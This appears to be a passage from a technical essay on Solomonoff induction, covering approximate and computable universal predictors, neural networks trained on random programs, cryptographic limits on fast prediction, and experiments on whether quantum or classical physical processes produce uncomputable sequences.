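Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, answer this question for a stand-in ρ and an ideal mixture ξ. They measure the distance between the two by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected amount by which ρ's total log-loss exceeds ξ's on data drawn from ξ. Drawing data from ξ means picking a source at random according to its prior weight and then drawing a sequence from that source. Suppose the divergence is at most η bits over the whole infinite sequence.

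The guarantee for a single source μ contains two terms. Up to a constant factor, the total expected squared error of ρ is at most

K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ).

The ideal mixture has only the first term. The second term arises because a source with a K-bit description has a prior weight of about 2^(−K), so errors on that source add little to the average that η measures. If we average over sources by prior weight, however, the extra error is at most 0.69·η.

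If η = 0.001 and K(μ) = 30, then, ignoring constants, the extra error on the source μ can be on the order of 0.001 × 2^30, or about 1.07 million. The average extra error over all sources is at most about 0.0007. The ideal mixture's total error on μ would be at most about 21.

Li and Teng prove that errors this large can really occur, by constructing a bad stand-in:

1. Pick a computable sequence with an opening string to which ξ gives a probability of only 2^(−30).
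2. Let ρ copy ξ everywhere except after this opening string. There, as long as the data follow the chosen sequence, let ρ give each bit probability one half for the next N steps.
3. If the data come from ξ, they begin with the opening string only once in 1.07 billion cases, and each changed prediction then costs at most one bit on average. The changes therefore add at most N · 2^(−30) bits to the divergence, so η = 0.001 allows N to be about 1.07 million.
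4. If the data are the chosen sequence, ρ makes all of the changed predictions. They add the squared errors for both possible bits, so each of these coin-toss predictions counts as 1/2, for a total of about 537,000.

Multiplying 537,000 by the weight 2^(−30) gives 0.0005, which is why the average barely changes.

The theorem allows such failures but doesn't show that ordinary methods of approximation produce them. It assumes that the predictor's divergence from the universal mixture stays finite over the infinite sequence, and no computable predictor can meet that condition. If one did, its total squared error would be finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. The guarantee can therefore apply to a computable predictor only up to some fixed number of bits. No program can take a length and an accuracy and always return a suitable predictor, because we could then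 use it to calculate the mixture's probabilities to any accuracy, and those probabilities are uncomputable.

Li and Teng also describe a partial remedy, giving more weight to an important group of sources. Suppose someone reserves 1% of the mixture for a group whose original weight was 2^(−30), then approximates the new mixture to within η = 0.001. The average extra error on the group, compared with a predictor designed for that group, is then at most about 6. But the user has to know beforehand which sources will matter.

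### Competing with every primitive-recursive forecaster

Despite Putnam's argument, a computable predictor can match a large class of rivals, as long as a program can list them and each one always gives an answer. Leshem uses the class of primitive-recursive forecasters, which are programs that always finish because the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. This class includes most practical forecasting methods, as well as trained language models with fixed weights and limited numerical precision.

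The predictor goes through a numbered list of these forecasters and brings them in gradually. Forecaster number e joins after e(e + 1)/2 bits with a starting weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)). Each forecaster's weight then falls exponentially as its losses grow, and the prediction is the weighted average of the active forecasters' predictions. Leshem measures loss as the expected number of wrong guesses by someone who guesses at random using the stated probabilities. On every sequence, after N bits, the number of wrong guesses beyond those of forecaster e is at most

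e(e + 1)/2 + √N · (ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43).

For forecaster number 100, this is about 14,700 in the first million bits, or 1.5%, and about 311,000 in the first billion, or 0.03%. No predictor can make it grow more slowly than √N, because on coin tosses one of the two constant guesses, always 0 or always 1, usually ends up ahead by an amount on the order of √N.

The predictor also does well on random data. Its error rate on typical output from any computable stationary ergodic source approaches the lowest that any computable predictor can achieve. The same holds for some sources that change over time, including ones with a hidden state whose rules change on a primitive-recursive schedule.

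By Putnam's argument, this predictor can't itself be primitive-recursive. It can also do much better than any of the forecasters it combines. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive forecaster is eventually wrong about half the time. With a suitable list of forecasters, the combined predictor gets at most about 13,400 of the first million bits wrong on average. However, a suitable list includes forecasters that store longer and longer opening stretches of the sequence, so whoever prepared the list had to know the sequence already.

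The bound becomes weak for forecasters far down the list. If the list is ordered by length, a forecaster with a 30-bit program could be about the billionth and would join only after some 6 × 10^17 bits. M's regret against the same forecaster is at most 30 bits plus a constant. Part of this gap comes from the gradual start. Leshem notes that a computable mixture scored by log-loss could have regret that doesn't grow with the length of the data. With the same starting weights, its regret against the billionth forecaster would be at most about 60 bits. But calculating its predictions accurately after n bits of patternless data could require running around 2^n forecasters. The version with a gradual start runs only a few at a time, but each may need enormous computing time.

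### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate M. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generate training sequences by running random programs on a universal machine, with limits on program length and running time. The network learns to predict each next symbol with as little log-loss as possible. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has seen so far.

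If the network could represent any predictor and training were perfect, its predictions would match those of the Bayesian mixture of the sampled programs. Raising the limits on the programs' length and running time would bring this mixture closer to M. In 2026 Tim Genewein and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier paper, presented this training as a way to learn compression, since a predictor with low log-loss can be used to store data in few bits. They also named imperfect training as an open problem, which Li and Teng then studied.

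Rare sources are difficult for such a network because its training data may contain no examples of them. Under the universal prior, a source with a 30-bit description produces about one training sequence in 1.07 billion. A network trained on 100 million sequences has about a 9% chance of having seen even one example from it. The network may still predict the source well by generalising from similar ones, but its average training loss would be almost the same whether or not it does.

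Li and Teng prove that the error due to a limited number of training sequences shrinks exponentially as that number grows, but the rate depends on the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all sequences of 100 bits are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−100), and their proof gives a useful bound only with roughly 2^200 training sequences. Something else, such as a similarity between the sources that people care about, must therefore explain why trained networks perform well in practice. The theory also covers only test sequences as long as the training sequences.

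A related argument concerns untrained networks. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random and looked at which functions it computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often than others, and the team saw a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may help explain why networks generalise well. But he objects to treating this bias as a version of M's, because it favours patterns that one particular compression method can detect.

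### What can run quickly

A predictor that finishes in a reasonable time faces tighter limits than one that is merely computable. Kosoy gives fast algorithms with proven mistake bounds for highly repetitive sequences. One bound depends on the size of the smallest straight-line program for the data. A straight-line program is a list of rules that each build a longer string by joining earlier ones. If the smallest such program has m rules, the algorithm makes at most a constant times m · log₂ n mistakes on n bits.

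The Thue–Morse sequence is an example where this bound is strong. It starts with 0, and each stage appends a copy of everything so far with all the bits flipped, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. After 20 stages it has about a million bits, but roughly 40 rules are enough to build it, so the bound is about 800 mistakes, ignoring constants.

If modern cryptography is secure, no fast predictor can do well on every sequence that has a short program. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys results that link efficient general prediction to the absence of secure cryptography. For example, a secure generator might turn a 256-bit key into a million bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. M would lose only about 256 bits on them, plus the length of the generator's program and a constant. An efficient predictor that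 does not know the key would lose close to a million bits, because doing noticeably better would distinguish the output from coin tosses.

### Comparing the losses

The table gives total log-loss in bits over the first million bits of data, ignoring constants.

| Data | Weight under M | Loss of M | Loss of a runnable predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's sequence against a predictor with a 10,000-bit program | Positive | At most 10,000 | About 1,000,000 for that predictor |
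| Output of a secure generator with a 256-bit key | Positive | At most 256 plus the length of the generator | About 1,000,000 for any efficient predictor |
| Halting sequence of an effectively optimal machine | Zero | At most 31 | A fixed share of the data for each predictor |
| Coin with an uncomputable bias near 0.3 | Zero | About 881,000 | About 881,000 for Laplace's rule |
| Ω | Zero | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |

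M's advantage doesn't depend on whether a sequence's prior weight is zero. The advantage is large on the two computable sequences at the top and on the halting sequence, where, by Barzdin's lemma, every computable predictor loses at a positive rate. On the coin and on Ω, M and a simple program do about equally well.

These comparisons weaken the objection that zero weight makes M a poor predictor, because the regret bound means no computable predictor can do better than M by more than a constant. They also weaken the usual defence, because M's low loss on the halting sequence doesn't help someone who must use a computer. Every program they could run would do much worse. Their extra loss from being unable to run M will be far larger than any extra loss M incurs, relative to a computable predictor, by giving uncomputable sequences zero weight.

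## Physical evidence that uncomputable sequences occur

M's loss on an uncomputable sequence can be tiny or as large as that of coin tossing, so it matters which of these sequences, if any, occur in nature. The usual reason for expecting none is the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a physical system can calculate a function if and only if a Turing machine can. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) traces it to a 1985 paper by the physicist David Deutsch.

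The original Church–Turing thesis, from 1936, concerns what people can work out by following fixed rules. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* notes that people often confuse it with the physical thesis. The evidence for the original thesis is very strong, but *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that the thesis puts no limit on the laws of physics. The physical thesis needs its own support. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) points to the many physical systems that computers have simulated successfully, and mentions a proposal to make the physical thesis an axiom of physics, like the impossibility of perpetual motion.

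Nature's records could be uncomputable even if the physical thesis is true. The thesis covers functions that someone can reliably use a system to calculate, and a random process doesn't calculate any function chosen in advance. In *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, Szudzik (2012) says that computable laws can describe radioactive decay. Another of his models also has computable laws, yet some possible histories of its noisy detector contain uncomputable records. Deterministic laws don't guarantee computable records either, because a chaotic system can amplify ever finer details of an uncomputable starting position.

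### From quantum measurement to uncomputable outcomes

Quantum measurement provides the best case for uncomputable records. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for most measurements, and physicists can set up a measurement that gives 0 or 1, each with probability one half. An endless run of such results, like an endless run of fair coin flips, is uncomputable with probability one.

Cristian Calude, Karl Svozil, Alastair Abbott and others have argued for a stronger conclusion, that some measurements always produce uncomputable sequences. Their argument needs a system with at least three possible outcomes, such as a spin-1 particle. Measuring it amounts to asking three compatible yes-or-no questions, of which exactly one gets a yes. The same question can belong to many different triples. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum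 Randomness*, reason as follows:

1. Prepare the particle so that the answer to one question is certainly yes.
2. Choose a second question whose answer is uncertain according to quantum theory.
3. Suppose the second question also had a definite answer before the measurement, whatever else was measured with it. The rule of one yes per triple then fixes the answers to more and more questions, until some triple contains no yes at all. This is impossible, so the second question had no definite answer. The team calls this value indefiniteness.
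4. Repeat the preparation and the measurement forever. If a program could generate all the results, each would have been predictable and would therefore have had a definite value beforehand. This contradicts step 3, so the sequence is uncomputable.

By the same reasoning, no program can correctly give infinitely many of the results, even if it skips the others. The 2012 proof covered only certain pairs of questions. *A variant of the Kochen-Specker theorem localising value indefiniteness* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2015) extended step 3 to every question of this kind that is incompatible with the prepared one.

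The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Each measurement has a single result, which the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics denies.
- A definite value doesn't depend on what else is measured. Physicists who want every measurement to have a predetermined result usually reject this.
- Preparing a state fixes the answer to the question of whether the system is in that state.
- If a program generates all the results, the results had definite values in advance.

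The last assumption is questionable. A fair coin could land heads forever, although the probability of this is zero. A program would then match every toss even though nothing had determined the tosses beforehand. But the assumption matters little here. In a later paper, Abbott, Calude and others acknowledge that replacing "with probability one" by "with certainty" gives no observable advantage for finite strings.

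### Comparing quantum bits with pseudorandom bits

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short seed into a long string that looks random. Its output is computable, so several teams have looked for differences between such strings and strings produced by quantum processes. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues made an early large comparison in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010). The main later comparisons are in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018), *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability in the output* (Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer, 2021), and *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues, 2023).

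| Year | Quantum devices | Computable sources | Strings from each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Two that send photons through a beam splitter | Mathematica, Maple, π | 10 of 4.3 billion bits |
| 2018 | A superconducting circuit with three states | Four generators, π | 80 of 67 million bits |
| 2021 | One using vacuum fluctuations, one using entangled photons | Four generators | 100 of 1.7 billion bits |
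| 2023 | A superconducting circuit with three states | Two generators | 10 of 4.3 billion bits |

The clearest difference in the 2010 tests was how evenly short bit patterns occurred. The two quantum devices had average unevenness scores of about 207,000 and 337,000, while the computable sources scored between 40,000 and 60,000. This is poor evidence of uncomputability, because imperfect hardware also produces uneven patterns. A computable sequence can also be perfectly even. In Champernowne's sequence, which lists all binary strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and so on), all patterns of the same length occur equally often in the long run. The team found no difference in its entropy and primality tests.

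The later experiments used tests for prime numbers. The Solovay–Strassen method tests whether a number n is prime by running a quick check on randomly chosen smaller numbers. If n is composite, at least half of the possible choices reveal this. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that if the choices come from a sufficiently long and incompressible string, at least one of them always reveals it. A string that fails to reveal a composite number therefore lacks randomness, at least in principle.

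Abbott and colleagues tried four versions of this test in 2018. Two showed no difference between the sources. A third showed a difference, but it reversed direction when the team swapped all the zeros and ones. Swapping can't change whether a sequence is computable, so they attributed the difference to a slight bias in the quantum device. The fourth, which counts failures to expose composite numbers, was ambiguous because a difference appeared only in the unswapped strings.

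Kavulich and colleagues repeated the tests on strings 25 times as long and found no difference that pointed to uncomputability. Their entangled-photon device was slow, so they made each of its long strings by repeating 64,000 bits about 26,000 times. Two of the four tests didn't distinguish these repetitive strings from the others, which shows how little those tests can detect.

Agüero Trejo and colleagues describe their 2023 result as the first experimental demonstration of strong incomputability. When they tested the number 9, the quantum strings averaged 536 failures, compared with 266 and 260 for the two pseudorandom generators. Overall failure counts differed significantly (p = 0.0047). Agüero Trejo and colleagues interpret the extra failures as an advantage. Kavulich and colleagues treat such failures as a sign of too little randomness, and their interpretation fits the Chaitin–Schwartz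 theorem better.

The 2021 data also count against the claim. In that experiment, the vacuum device and the four pseudorandom generators averaged about 258 failures for the number 9, when scaled to the 2023 string length. The team found no significant difference among those five sources. The 2023 device therefore differed from another quantum device about as much as it differed from ordinary programs, a pattern that uncomputability can't explain.

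Bias could explain the result. For the number 9, the misleading choices are 1 and 8, which come from the bit groups 000 and 111, so long runs of equal bits can raise the count. The 2023 device typically identified its three states correctly only 95%, 88% and 78% of the time. The team reported no test with zeros and ones swapped.

*Indistinguishability between quantum randomness and pseudo-randomness under efficiently calculable randomness measures* (Tsurumaru, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect such tests to fail. It proves that if secure pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers assume, no efficient test can distinguish their output from quantum bits that a classical computer can efficiently simulate. The paper also compares data from IBM's quantum computers and an experiment in Innsbruck with pseudorandom strings matched for length and share of ones,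 and finds nearly the same results. *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs* (Mongia, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports results supporting the theorem for processed quantum bits, using statistical tests and a neural network trained to predict the data.

Testing the device itself avoids this problem. In *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and Stoica (2026) propose attaching a second optical circuit that reverses each step of the first, then checking whether the photon returns to its original state. This would help show that the device works as the theory describes, but it wouldn't test whether the output is uncomputable.

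### Why a finite record can't settle the question

No test of a finite record, however long, can prove that a sequence is uncomputable. A program can store any finite string, print it, and then print zeros forever, so every finite record is the beginning of a computable sequence. It is also the beginning of uncomputable sequences, because adding, deleting or changing finitely many bits never changes whether a sequence is computable.

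The 2018 paper illustrates this with a box that prints the binary digits of π, starting at the ten-billionth. The output would seem random to someone who didn't know what was inside, and it would pass the standard statistical tests. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) says that defining randomness as incompressibility is unsuitable for practical finite data, because the definition applies to infinitely long sequences. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) suggests that there may be an undiscovered theorem explaining why no accessible procedure can verify incomputability in nature.

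Evidence for uncomputable records must therefore come from studying the processes that produce them. For example, experiments on entangled particles have ruled out explanations in which local hidden properties fix every result. They support the view that quantum outcomes are truly random, in which case an infinite sequence of them would be uncomputable with probability one. The experiments still allow some deterministic explanations, such as those in which distant events influence each other.

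### A wave with an uncomputable height

Classical physics is another possible source of uncomputable numbers. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying the ordinary wave equation can start in a computable shape and later reach an uncomputable one.

This can happen in three dimensions because a wave can focus. Suppose the wave starts at rest, travels at speed 1, and has a height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a centre. At time t, the height at the centre is

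f(t) + t · f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of the starting shape. A ripple can be very low and still steep. For example, the ripple 0.001 · sin(1000(r − 1)) is never higher than a thousandth, but its slope at r = 1 is 1. At time 1, it produces a height of 1 at the centre.

We can use this to build a simplified version of their example:

1. Run all programs side by side and number the ripples in the order in which programs halt.
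2. If the i-th program to halt is number n on the list of programs, add a ripple with slope 2^(−n) at r = 1 and height at most 2^(−i).
3. The starting height is computable everywhere, because all the ripples after the k-th add at most 2^(−k).
4. At time 1, the height at the centre is the sum of 2^(−n) over all programs that halt. The binary digits of this number are the halting sequence.

The starting heights are computable, but the slopes at r = 1 are not, because a program near the top of the list may take a very long time to halt and then add a steep ripple. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* states that, under mild conditions, a linear operation turns every computable input into a computable output exactly when it is bounded, meaning that it magnifies any input by at most a fixed factor. Focusing is not bounded if we measure the input only by its height. The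 one-dimensional wave equation doesn't involve slopes in this way, and *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) describes the equation as only "purportedly" violating the Church–Turing thesis.

Finite precision makes the effect useless in practice. Leaving out every ripple after the hundredth changes the starting height by less than one part in 10^30, but could greatly change the final height. Nobody could prepare the wave accurately enough to control the result. Reading 100 digits of the final height would require a precision of about one part in 10^30. Even if someone could read a million digits, M's total loss on them would be at most about 31 bits, plus a constant, because the digits are the halting sequence.

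### What M loses on quantum data

For prediction, a quantum device that produces fair, independent bits is just like a coin. Over a string of 4.3 billion bits, a physicist who knows the device's probability law loses 4.3 billion bits. If that law takes 1,000 bits to describe, M's expected loss is larger by at most 1,000 bits plus a constant. The sequence's zero weight adds no further loss.

Real devices have biases that may be uncomputable numbers, but learning a fixed bias adds only about 16 bits, plus a constant, to M's total log loss over the same string.

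The argument from value indefiniteness shows only that no program can correctly give infinitely many of the bits. This also holds for some sequences that M predicts with very little loss, such as a typical sequence of coin tosses with each toss repeated in the factorial blocks described earlier. A program that gave infinitely many correct bits of this sequence would also give infinitely many of the original tosses, which is impossible. The argument therefore doesn't determine how well M predicts quantum data, because M's loss depends on the probabilities of the results, which the proof of uncomputability doesn't supply. Calude and colleagues note that the proof also leaves open whether the results are algorithmically random.

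### Looking for a halting oracle in nature

Quantum randomness may produce an uncomputable sequence, but nobody can choose which one. A harder question would arise if some physical process reliably produced a particular uncomputable sequence, such as the answers to halting questions or the digits of Ω.

General relativity allows a more direct possibility, because its equations have solutions, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, in which a computer can run forever while an observer sees its entire history in a finite time. The computer could run a program and send a signal if it halts. If no signal arrived, the observer would know that the program never halts. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* uses this example to argue that the original Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule out such machines. The 2023 paper on quantum bits cites work suggesting that the motion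 of several bodies under gravity could also encode the halting problem.

These are mathematical possibilities, and nobody has observed a physical process that reliably answers halting questions. Lloyd (2013) points out in *Uncomputability and physical law* that some basic questions in physics have uncomputable answers, but M has nothing to predict unless some system displays those answers. Even then, an ordinary program could also produce any finite run of correct answers, as with Wei Dai's alien box.
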